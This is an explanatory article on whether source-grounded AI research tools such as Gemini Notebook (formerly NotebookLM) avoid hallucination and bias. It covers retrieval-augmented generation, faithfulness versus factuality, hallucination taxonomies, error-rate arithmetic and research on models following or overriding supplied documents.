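# Source-grounded AI research tools: does grounding in uploaded documents prevent hallucination and bias?

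## What source-grounded research tools are and what is claimed for them

A source-grounded research tool is a program that answers questions and writes summaries from documents that the user uploads or the software finds. Its answers usually include citations that link to the source passages. The best-known example is Google's Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook and expands code execution*, reports that more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organizations use it. Nouswise is a smaller competitor. Aleinikov (2026), in *Nouswise vs NotebookLM*, says it offers document libraries that users can reuse across projects and an interface that lets other programs query them. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also accept uploaded files, and users can get something similar by telling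 them to answer only from those files.

The common method is grounding: supplying documents to a language model and asking it to base its output on them. The word names the method and not its success. A grounded model can still produce a hallucination, which here means a statement that the tool presents as coming from the documents and that the documents do not support. (Many writers use "hallucination" more loosely, for any false statement by an AI, and the advertising for these tools seldom makes clear which sense it intends.)

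### How a language model answers from documents

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Engineers set those numbers by running the network over an enormous body of text, having it predict each next piece, and adjusting the numbers to make the predictions better. To write, the model takes the text in front of it and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. In symbols, each step computes

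p(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters.

Information can enter that formula through θ or through "text so far". If you ask a model for the capital of France and give it no other input, "Paris" has to come from θ, which holds what the model absorbed in training, called parametric knowledge. If you paste in the minutes of a private meeting and ask who chaired it, the name has to come from "text so far". The context window is the maximum length of that text.

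Grounding changes the text given to the model and leaves its parameters, θ, unchanged. It can hardly remove what the model learned about France in training, because that is stored in the same parameters as its command of English, and nothing in the method separates the two. A grounded model therefore has the documents in addition to its training rather than instead of it, and much of what people write about these tools gets this wrong.

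Most tools that handle large collections use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of thirty-nine researchers, explains that a search system first finds documents relevant to the user's prompt, and a language model then composes an answer from them. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook*, when a notebook holds many sources, the tool likewise retrieves the information most relevant to the question and then builds a response from it. Google doesn't describe the finer steps, but the standard design works roughly as follows.

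Suppose a user uploads 50 reports on a city's buses to a notebook, each about 20,000 words long, and then asks why ridership fell in 2019. On upload, the software extracts the reports' text and splits it into passages of, say, 250 words, which makes 4,000 passages. Extraction can leave content out. According to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, Gemini Notebook does not import footnotes or comments from Google files, and it takes only the text of a web page and only the transcript of a video. A qualification in a footnote may therefore never reach the model.

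Next comes embedding. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, a vector. Its training makes passages with similar meanings come out as vectors that point in similar directions. When the user's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares the question q with every passage p, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

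similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

A passage about falling passenger numbers can score well for a question about ridership even if it never uses that word. Many systems also run an ordinary keyword search, then use another model to re-rank the best candidates. Such a system might keep the top 20 passages.

The software now assembles the model's input. It starts with instructions to answer from the passages provided, mark which passage supports each statement, and say so if the answer is not there. The 20 labeled passages come next, followed by the earlier conversation and the question. At 250 words each, the passages total 5,000 words, or half of one percent of the notebook, and the model receives none of the rest. It generates its reply token by token, as just described. To add citations, either the model includes the passage labels in its reply or a separate program matches the finished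 sentences to passages afterwards. The interface then turns the labels into links. Neither method establishes whether the linked passage supports the sentence.

An answer can thus go wrong before the model writes anything. If the real cause of the fall was a change to school timetables, and the only report that mentions it does so in a chapter that never discusses passenger numbers, the search may rank that passage two-hundredth. The model will then explain the fall using only the 20 passages it received. Google advises users whose question goes unanswered to make it more specific, which helps the search. Google has also changed the search itself. *Chat in NotebookLM* (Agrawal, 2025) describes a step that generates intermediate questions from the user's original one and explores the sources "from multiple angles" before composing a reply.

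The alternative is to skip the search and place every document in the context window. Agrawal announced in the same post that NotebookLM's chat would use the full million-token window of Google's Gemini models on all plans. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is some 750,000 words, easily enough for fifty journal articles but too few for the bus reports, which total a million words. A free notebook at its limits, with 50 sources of 500,000 words each, would hold 25 million words, over thirty times what fits in the window. Big collections therefore still need retrieval, and Google uses both methods together without telling users how many sources count as "many".

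Putting everything in the context window removes the risk that the search misses the right passage. But in a talk that Hagen and colleagues summarize, Qingyao Ai of Tsinghua University noted that longer inputs and more documents take more computation and can make answers worse, especially when the task requires complex reasoning.

### From Project Tailwind to Gemini Notebook

NotebookLM started in mid-2022 with a small team at Google Labs, Google's arm for experimental products. Four or five people working part-time built the first prototype in six weeks, according to *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025). Google showed it as Project Tailwind at its developer conference in May 2023 and began releasing it as NotebookLM that July to a small group of users in the United States. At first it accepted only Google Docs. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews, which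 turn a user's sources into a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic hosts, and this feature brought the product wide attention. On July 16, 2026, Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook and kept it as a standalone tool.

Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing NotebookLM*, that the model "only has access to the source material that you've chosen to ...". Taken literally, this was incomplete, because the model also draws on its trained parameters, θ. But it was a fair description of the documents, since the model had only those the user had picked, and the user had presumably read some of them.

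The tool no longer has to work that way. An upgrade in June 2026 gave each notebook a cloud computer on which the model can write and run code, and let the chat use Google Search to collect sources from just a rough idea. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, assured users that "You're still in control of the sources that you add". This is true in that the user approves each import, but approving search results by title and one-line description is a much weaker form of control than uploading a thesis one has spent a year on.

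Gemini Notebook includes Deep Research, a feature that browses up to hundreds of websites and writes a multi-page report on what it finds. The user can import that report into the notebook as a source, where it has the same standing as a document written by a person. An answer can then reproduce the report exactly, with a correct citation, and still repeat a mistake that the software made when it summarized the websites.

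Answers are also less directly tied to the documents when the model runs code. If it runs a program to calculate yearly growth from a spreadsheet of monthly sales, the resulting figure appears in none of the sources. The figure may well be right, but to verify it a reader has to check the program and the data rather than click through to a quotation.

Google's own documentation is partly out of date. A tip in Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that chat responses "only use data from your sources", but the same page lists searching the web among the actions available in chat and tells users that they can use the chat "with or without sources". The tip could be consistent with web search if each page counts as a source once the user has imported it, but it is not consistent with a chat that has no sources. Users can also open the same notebooks in the Gemini app, Google's general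 chatbot, where chats can include web searches and any of Gemini's other tools, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*.

When the set of sources is no longer closed, each source still has a name and the user can still open it, but the user may not have known what was in the set before asking.

### Three claims about grounding

People make at least three different claims for these tools: that grounding reduces hallucination, that it eliminates hallucination, and that it removes bias. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

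Google's own claim is modest. In the 2023 announcement, Martin and Johnson wrote that source-grounding "does seem to reduce the risk of model 'hallucinations'" and told users always to check responses against the original material. Google still warns in its help pages that Gemini Notebook "can make mistakes" and tells users of the newer chat functions to "double check it". Librarians at the University of North Dakota go a little further in their guide *AI*, writing that the method "dramatically cuts down" on hallucinations, but they add a caveat about sources that are unclear, contradictory or at odds with reality.

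Google's published figures do not measure the size of the reduction. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat report that the upgraded system beat its predecessor in over 65 percent of side-by-side comparisons, and in 69.9 percent of those on large documents. A win rate does not measure how often either system makes unsupported statements, so two systems that make them in one answer out of five could yield the same 65 percent as two that make them in one out of five hundred. The comparison's accuracy category also combines groundedness with correctness and relevance, so an answer could win by being more useful without being more faithful to its sources.

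The claim that grounding eliminates hallucination comes mostly from reviewers. A writer for Geeky Gadgets states that NotebookLM's approach "eliminates the risk of hallucinations", and the newsletter Learn Prompting's *Google's Most Useful AI Tool Isn't Gemini* says that grounding "effectively eliminates the potential for hallucinations". AI Tool Briefing's *Google NotebookLM Review 2026* makes the strongest claim, that the tool "doesn't hallucinate because it can't". The reviewer argues that the tool works with "No training data" and "only knows what you teach it", so it supposedly has nothing to make things up from.

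The premise is false because a model with no training could not write a sentence. The author Steven Johnson, who co-wrote the 2023 announcement and has worked on the product since its early days, reprints a more accurate description by the journalist Bill Wasik in his newsletter essay *Machine Readable*. Wasik describes an AI whose training covers almost the whole internet, "even if it constrains its answers to the uploaded sources". Such a constraint can fail because it relies on instructions and training that make certain outputs more likely.

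Even if a tool drew only on the uploaded documents, it could still misstate what they say. Suppose a bus report says "the council considered closing route 9", and the tool answers that the council closed route 9. The answer uses nothing from outside the report, but the report does not support it.

The reviewer also reports a test in which NotebookLM, asked for every mention of a certain contract clause, returned seven, with page numbers. The reviewer says ChatGPT "would have invented an eighth", but that is a guess. Even though the seven mentions were real, they don't show that NotebookLM found them all.

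Google has sometimes made nearly as absolute a claim about a narrower behaviour, abstention, which means declining to answer when the documents do not contain the answer. In its *Frequently asked questions*, which still uses the old product name, Google writes, "If the answer isn't in the source material, it won't provide a response." In the corresponding entry under the new name, Google writes only that the tool "is designed to" answer from the uploaded sources. The softer wording is more credible because it describes an aim.

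Users can move from accepting the modest claim to accepting the strong one without anyone arguing for it. Sood (2026), in *After the latest NotebookLM update, I'm rethinking how much I trust AI*, recalls checking the tool's first answers about a psychology thesis paragraph by paragraph and finding them "consistently on the right track". Sood had written the thesis and was well placed to spot mistakes, but most people who upload 50 documents have not written them. In a poll of 365 readers alongside the article, 69 percent said that they trust AI tools for research but always double-check the facts. Because the poll relied on self-reports, it probably overstates how much readers check.

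The claim that grounding removes bias is harder to find stated explicitly. People tend to infer it, reasoning that a chatbot's slant comes from its training data, so a tool that answers from their own documents won't have it. Johnson comes close to the claim in *Machine Readable*, where he argues that a curated set of sources lets the AI explore new ideas and "not just resort to its typical 'average' response". His argument is more about originality than impartiality, but it rests on the same idea, that the documents replace whatever the model would have produced by default.

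Johnson's own example, however, shows that the tool's answers depend on which sources the user chooses. Researching a possible book on the California Gold Rush, he loaded a modern history and a memoir by a member of the militia that entered the Yosemite Valley in 1851. He then found and added two accounts of the people the militia drove out, and asked what they contained that the first two lacked. Among other things, the answer pointed to short biographies of individual Yosemite Indians, one of whom struck him as a possible main character. The tool could make that comparison because Johnson had already noticed whose side was missing. With only the first two books, its answers could have been just as well cited but would have had no such biographies to draw on. Johnson also complains in the same essay that current models "are tuned to be a little too supportive" of a writer's ideas. That slant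 comes from training, and his careful choice of sources had not removed it.

Before the seminar that Hagen and colleagues report on, the organizers asked participants for open problems, and one that participants named was detecting bias in the responses of RAG systems. The University of British Columbia's *Tips for Researchers Using NotebookLM* suggests adding notes to a notebook to flag a source that is "inaccurate, outdated, or biased". The tool can then draw on those notes in later answers, which may well help if the user has already noticed the bias.

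## Faithfulness to a document and how it differs from truth

An output is faithful when the supplied documents support every statement in it, and factual when every statement is true, whatever the documents contain. Most uploaded documents are largely accurate, so the two properties usually occur together and are easy to confuse.

Suppose one of the bus reports states that ridership fell by 8 percent, and a user asks the tool for the figure. If ridership did fall by 8 percent, the answer "8 percent" is both faithful and true. If the 8 is a misprint for 3, the same answer is faithful but false, and the user gets a wrong number with a citation that matches the report. If the model learned the correct figure in training and answers "3 percent", the answer is true but unfaithful to the report. An answer of "12 percent" is neither faithful nor true.

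*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example of an answer that is true but unfaithful. A document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. *HalluLens* classes this as a hallucination. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the people labeling data for *FaithBench* the same rule: "Do not confuse 'faithful' with 'factual'."

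*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends the strict rule, which holds a model to its documents even when they are wrong, with the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so what the model remembers from training is a poor guide, and the company's own documents are the authority. The rule also lets a reader check every claim by looking at the documents alone. But when a document is wrong, the rule can count a helpful correction as an error. If a document places the Olympics on Mars, the most helpful reply would probably report this and add that they took place in Paris, which the strict rule forbids.

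Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" means departing from the source document or from the truth. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want researchers to state, for every evaluation, what counts as true and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without that information, readers can't tell what a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40 percent means.

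### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual division of unfaithful statements into two kinds comes from research on automatic summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four neural systems summarize 500 BBC news articles in one sentence each. They used the introductory sentence by each article's BBC journalist as a fifth summary. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words the article did not support.

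One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One summarization system called Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but not that he had held it. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because it misuses the article's own material. Another system named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because it adds something that is not in the article. The journalist's own summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but this is also extrinsic because the article did not mention the year.

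All three annotators found a hallucination in 73 to 79 percent of the summaries written by the systems, which are long obsolete, and in 77 percent of those written by journalists. The journalists knew their subject and added facts that the article lacked. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these additions were true, whereas over 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The term "hallucination" therefore covers both a reporter's background knowledge and a system's inventions, and only checking the facts outside the article can distinguish them.

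Maynez and colleagues therefore argued that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they are factual and improve it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise notes that true additions could improve summaries. Accepting such additions suits a news summary better than an answer about a subscription plan, because a news reader can look up the year of an election.

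The meanings of the two terms have since shifted. In the common current usage, set out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that can't be checked against the source but may be true. The rest of this section uses the terms this way. This meaning of "intrinsic" is narrower than the original. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, Maynez and colleagues would count "President Obama" as intrinsic, though it contradicts nothing in the article. Bang and colleagues instead use "intrinsic" for anything that the input contradicts or fails to support, and "extrinsic" for anything inconsistent with the model's training data. The journalist's "2016" would be extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and intrinsic for Bang and colleagues,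 so rates of "intrinsic hallucination" from different papers may not be comparable.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give annotators a test for whether a source supports a statement. They call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source P with it and an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

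The test has two steps. The annotator first sees only the output and any earlier conversation, and judges whether the output is clear. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". In context, this means George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released, and the annotator will test that full statement. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because a reader who has seen it tends to fill gaps in the output without noticing. Next, the annotator reads the source. According to it, Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968, so the statement passes, even though his age at the release appears nowhere in the source.

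A claim can be faithful to a document without being true. If a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, then "According to the document, the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars" is correct. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure, but they fail any output that is misleadingly phrased, lacks important context or changes even slight details. They also judge a summary as a whole, because two phrases that the source supports separately can misrepresent it when joined, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

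A summary can score high on faithfulness without being a good summary. In a sample of 200 news articles, a system that only copied sentences passed 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for highlights written by journalists.

### One passage and six sentences

Here is an invented passage about an invented city:

> Ridership on Harwick's buses fell from 10 million trips in 2018 to 9 million in 2019. The city raised the adult fare from $2.00 to $2.50 in January 2019. A consultant's survey suggests that the higher fare may have contributed to the fall. In March the council considered closing route 9 but voted to keep it.

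A summary might contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence | What the writer did | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bus trips in Harwick dropped from 10 million in 2018 to 9 million in 2019. | Paraphrased | Yes |
| Ridership fell by 10 percent in 2019. | Drew a valid inference | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Ridership was falling even before the Covid-19 pandemic. | Used background knowledge | Only together with an outside fact |
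| The council voted to close route 9. | Contradicted the passage | No (intrinsic hallucination) |
| The higher fare contributed to the fall. | Dropped a hedge | No, the passage has only "may have" |
| Older passengers were the most likely to stop riding. | Invented a detail | No (extrinsic hallucination) |

Competent readers would agree about the paraphrase, the contradiction and the invented detail. The claim about older passengers might still be true, and the consultant's full survey might contain it. If the user uploaded that survey, the same claim could become faithful. Faithfulness therefore depends on which documents count as supplied. In a tool that uses retrieval, these could be the 20 passages that the model received or all 50 reports in the notebook. Yu and colleagues count only the retrieved passages.

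If the passage rounds its figures to the nearest million, the real fall could be anything from almost nothing to 19 percent, so a careful reader would want the answer to say at least "about 10 percent". Rashkin and colleagues list calculations like this among the hard cases. Their example is adding up the running times of three films to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, which also requires knowing that the three films make up the trilogy.

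Readers would disagree most about the pandemic. The sentence is true and probably useful, but it depends on knowing when the pandemic began. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, made a separate category for such cases. Let D be the document, E the reader's knowledge of the world, and ⊨ "logically implies". Their main categories for a sentence s are then:

- supported: D ⊨ s
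- contradicting: D ⊨ not-s
- out-dependent: D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do
- fabricated: D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not imply it

The pandemic sentence is out-dependent. Yu and colleagues would call it baseless, but Maynez and colleagues would probably welcome it. An annotator's verdict can also depend on their background knowledge. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article that says a golfer first wore "a green jacket" in 1963, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would see that the article supports the summary, but anyone else would have to look it up.

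Changing "may have contributed" to "contributed" is an error under most written rules, though many readers would accept it in a casual summary. Bao and colleagues treat the change from "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat" as a clear error. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to be less certain than its source, but not more. "Contributed" does not contradict "may have contributed", so the error isn't intrinsic in the current sense. It isn't a typical extrinsic error either, because all the sentence's material comes from the passage. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labeled answers, has a better-fitting category called "subtle conflict", which covers wording that changes the source's meaning without openly contradicting it.

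### How much of the boundary is judgment

Bao and colleagues gave the doubtful cases their own labels. They collected ten language models' summaries of 75 passages, choosing passages where automatic detectors disagreed so that people would spend their time on hard cases. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, shared the work. They could mark part of a summary as "unwanted" if it was a plain hallucination, or "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but common sense, reasoning or world knowledge supported it well enough for a reader to accept it. "Questionable" was for cases where the answer depends on whom you ask.

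If a passage says a train is 2 hours and 45 minutes late, "almost 3 hours" is questionable. If it says a university has 23 percent minority students and international students from 90 nations, "a diverse student body" is benign. The passage never assesses diversity, but a reader could reasonably infer it.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Alpha was 0.749 with two classes, faithful and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third class, and to 0.582 when benign was instead merged with faithful and questionable became the third class. These scores came after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

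How strictly one counts hallucinations also changes which model looks best. On these hard cases, 48 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, which tied it for third place among the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign cases, its rate rose to 83 percent and it dropped to seventh. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 44 to 61 percent, but it moved from second to first. These models are old, so the percentages don't show how current tools perform, but a buyer comparing current tools could find that their ranking also depends on which cases are counted.

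Ding and colleagues considered the labels "benign" and "questionable" too vague, and relabeled many of the same passages under their own definitions, adding summaries by newer models. Of 2,044 sentences, 15 percent were unfaithful, 9 percent were out-dependent, and fewer than 1 percent were ambiguous, meaning they had two readings with different verdicts. Most of the gray area therefore seems to come from an unsettled rule about outside knowledge, and much less from unclear language. An evaluator can settle that rule in advance, but the choice can greatly change the measured error rate. For GPT-5, 6 percent of sentences were unfaithful and another 16 percent fell into the two unclear categories, so its error rate could be 6 percent or 22 percent, depending on whether the unclear sentences count as errors.

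### Errors per statement and errors per response

An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims, sentences or responses. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a customer asks about the rules for a free trial, and the model replies in one sentence that contains five claims. The documents support two of them, contradict two and don't mention the fifth. The error rate is 60 percent by claim and 100 percent by sentence or by response.

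For longer outputs the difference runs the other way, and a low rate per statement can become a high rate per response. If each statement has a probability p of being unsupported, and the n statements in a response are independent, the chance that the response contains at least one unsupported statement is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each statement has a 2 percent chance of error, the chance that a 30-statement response contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. At the same rate, the chance is about 10 percent for a five-statement answer and 87 percent for a 100-statement report. Reducing it to 5 percent for the 30-statement response would require an error rate of 0.17 percent per statement, or about one in 600.

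In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of medical notes that language models had written and found hallucinations in 1.47 percent. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Readers can't tell how much of that range reflects differences between the models without knowing whether each rate counts sentences or whole summaries.

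Independence is an assumption, and errors may cluster. Suppose the 30 statements form ten independent groups of three, and the statements in each group are either all right or all wrong. The error rate per statement is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one error in the response falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. If all 30 statements were right or wrong together, it would be 2 percent. At the other extreme, if no response ever contained more than one error, 60 percent of responses would contain one. An error rate of 2 percent per statement is therefore consistent with anywhere from 2 to 60 percent of responses containing an error.

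Errors may plausibly cluster because a model can build on its own mistakes. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), models answered factual questions from memory, and in 128 of 600 responses they stated a wrong fact and then made at least one further claim that depended on it. This seems less likely in summaries, because each sentence can draw directly on the document. Ding and colleagues checked whether an unfaithful sentence made the next one more likely to be unfaithful, and found only weak dependence. Their sample was too small to rule out moderate clustering, but 45 percent is probably still a better estimate for summaries than 18 percent.

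If errors cluster, a reader who finds one unsupported sentence has reason to distrust those around it. Otherwise, the reader learns little about the next sentence and has to check it anyway.

Some studies avoid the arithmetic by asking people to rate the accuracy of a whole response, but such ratings can hide errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared overall ratings of medical answers with judgments of each section. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating had an error in at least one section. Yu and colleagues, and Rashkin and colleagues, instead fail the whole output if any part fails.

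### Why omissions don't count

To measure faithfulness, an annotator goes through the statements in the output and looks for support for each one in the documents. A fact that the summary leaves out produces no statement to look up. The measure is in effect

supported statements in the output / all statements in the output

and adding more of the document's content need not improve it. "The council voted to keep route 9" would be a perfectly faithful summary of the Harwick passage, though it leaves out the fall in ridership that the passage is mainly about. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system could exploit this by always returning the first sentence of the document. A tool that returns seven genuine mentions of a contract clause and misses an eighth gets full marks for the same reason.

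To count omissions, someone must first decide which facts the summary should contain. In medicine, clinicians can do this reasonably well. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately and found a rate of 3.45 percent, more than twice the rate of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, also treats inaccuracy, hallucination and clinical omission as three types of error. With a notebook of 50 reports on buses, which facts are important depends on why the user is asking, and a summary can be slanted by what it leaves out even if the reports support every sentence in it.

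The exception is an omission that changes the meaning of what remains. "In March the council considered closing route 9" repeats the passage almost word for word, and might well pass if checked on its own. It should fail under the rules Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators, because a reader would not learn that the council voted to keep the route.

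## Why models depart from documents they have been given, and what reduces it

A grounded answer can depart from its documents for several reasons. The search may miss the right passage, or the passages it finds may not contain the answer. What the model learned in training may conflict with the documents, or the model may overlook a detail in a long input. Training also rewards models for answering when they ought to decline. Each cause has its own remedies, but most of them have a drawback, often that the tool refuses some questions it could have answered.

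### When the search returns the wrong passages

A model can't be faithful to a passage it never received. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 500 questions from Musique, a benchmark where each question requires combining two to four facts and comes with 20 passages. An automatic rater judged the passages insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. Across Musique and two other benchmarks, raising the limit on supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with enough information, and raising it further to 10,000 added almost nothing.

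One remedy is to run a keyword search and an embedding search and merge their rankings. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use several ways of merging. One of them, reciprocal rank fusion, scores a passage d by

score(d) = Σ 1 / (ε + rᵢ(d))

where rᵢ(d) is the passage's rank in search i and ε is a small constant. With ε = 1, a passage that ranks second in both searches scores 0.67, and a passage that ranks first in one and two-hundredth in the other scores about 0.5. Merging therefore favors passages that both searches rate well. It could still bury the chapter on school timetables from the bus example if only one search finds it. Mala and colleagues also tried adding related words to each question. The gains were marginal, and results sometimes got worse because words with several meanings brought in irrelevant passages.

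Irrelevant passages can also do harm. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that added a passage before questions models could answer from memory. Six models stopped giving those answers in over 60 percent of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. This is not entirely bad in a tool that should ignore its memory, provided the model then declines to answer.

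### When the passages do not contain the answer

Models often answer even when the documents they were given don't contain enough information. To study this, Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. With the added information that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a document that places the Olympics on Mars is sufficient for the question of where they took place.

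Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Gemma 2. The three larger models did well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, all four often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. (Joren and colleagues call any wrong answer a hallucination, whatever the documents contain.)

Supplying documents also made the larger models decline to answer less often. Claude's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent, and Gemini's from 100 to 18.6 percent. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident. Part of the fall is desirable, however, because the documents did answer many of the questions. Gemini's baseline of declining every question is also odd, and its fall may be due as much to the wording of the prompt as to overconfidence.

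The models also answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model filled a gap from memory, such as which role an actress played when the passages gave only her name. Joren and colleagues count such answers as successes because their ideal system combines documents with memory. Under the strict rule that holds a model to its documents, these answers are unfaithful, so a tool that blocked them would be more faithful but give fewer correct answers.

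Joren and colleagues' remedy lets an operator choose between answering more questions and making fewer errors. A small statistical model predicts whether an answer is wrong from two inputs: the language model's estimate that its answer is correct, and a rater's judgment of whether the context is sufficient. The system declines to answer if the predicted risk is above a threshold the operator sets. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the rater's judgment to the confidence estimate improved Gemini's accuracy by over 5 percent when the system answered about 70 percent of questions. It did not improve Gemma's accuracy on Musique.

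### When the document contradicts the model's memory

Early experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether models follow documents that contradict their training. According to Jeripity Venkata's review, Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models kept their remembered answer about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead gave models fluent passages written to support a different answer, and the models accepted it about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that the rest of a swapped passage still fits the original name, which gives the model a reason to doubt the passage. This is plausible, but he didn't test it directly.

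*ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), studied when models rely on memory over the supplied text and when they do the reverse. It also proposed a test of faithfulness that compares the probability a model assigns to its answer with and without the documents. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) tried this test in *Generate but Verify* as a way to catch unfaithful answers, and it did almost no better than approving every answer.

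Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about the directors, writers and genres of creative works. Each "document" was a single sentence with a wrong answer. When given the sentence and the question together, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. If the model had answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. For the best-known third of the facts, they fell to about 71 percent. Chatbots could likewise follow an uploaded document less often when the user asks the question before uploading it.

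Instructions mattered much more. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told five models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. Excluding replies that gave neither answer, all five followed the document every time when told to use only the document. When the models were given the same document but told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1 percent of the time, Claude 7.6 percent, and DeepSeek V3, the least compliant model, 70.8 percent.

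Telling a model to use only the sources therefore takes little effort and works well, at least when the source is one sentence that directly answers the question. The task is harder when the source is a notebook of 50 reports. The instruction works equally well when a document is false, so a model that follows it will name the wrong director if the document does.

Models are least likely to follow a document on facts that change over time or that people dispute, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which is based on a conference keynote. It reports that these two traits predict whether a model will follow the document better than a fact's popularity does. In Jeripity Venkata's sample of mostly stable facts, popularity was the better predictor. If the keynote's result carries over to source-grounded tools, they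 would be least likely to follow a document when it is most useful, such as after a city changes its bus fare or its mayor.

What a model remembers from training can also affect an answer without replacing it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, prepared 12 questions on each, and made ten versions of every introduction with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the totals adding up and the events in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of nine models, answered 95.67 percent of questions correctly with the real versions and 92.30 percent with the invented ones, which is a 78 percent increase in its error rate.

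When models got the invented versions wrong, though, they seldom gave the real-world answer (1.0 to 3.2 percent of failures on reasoning questions). Familiarity seems to help a model follow a text, and without it the model makes more mistakes of other kinds. In the models tested on mixtures, accuracy was lowest when about half the details were real and half invented, a mixture that resembles an internal document about a famous company. Scores on well-known subjects therefore probably slightly overstate accuracy for people who upload unpublished material.

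### Whether a model that sees only your documents can invent

The premise about access fails to distinguish what is in the model's input from what is in its weights. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the model, question and document stay the same, but changing the instruction brings back the remembered answer. That answer must therefore have been in the weights even when the model was answering "only" from the document.

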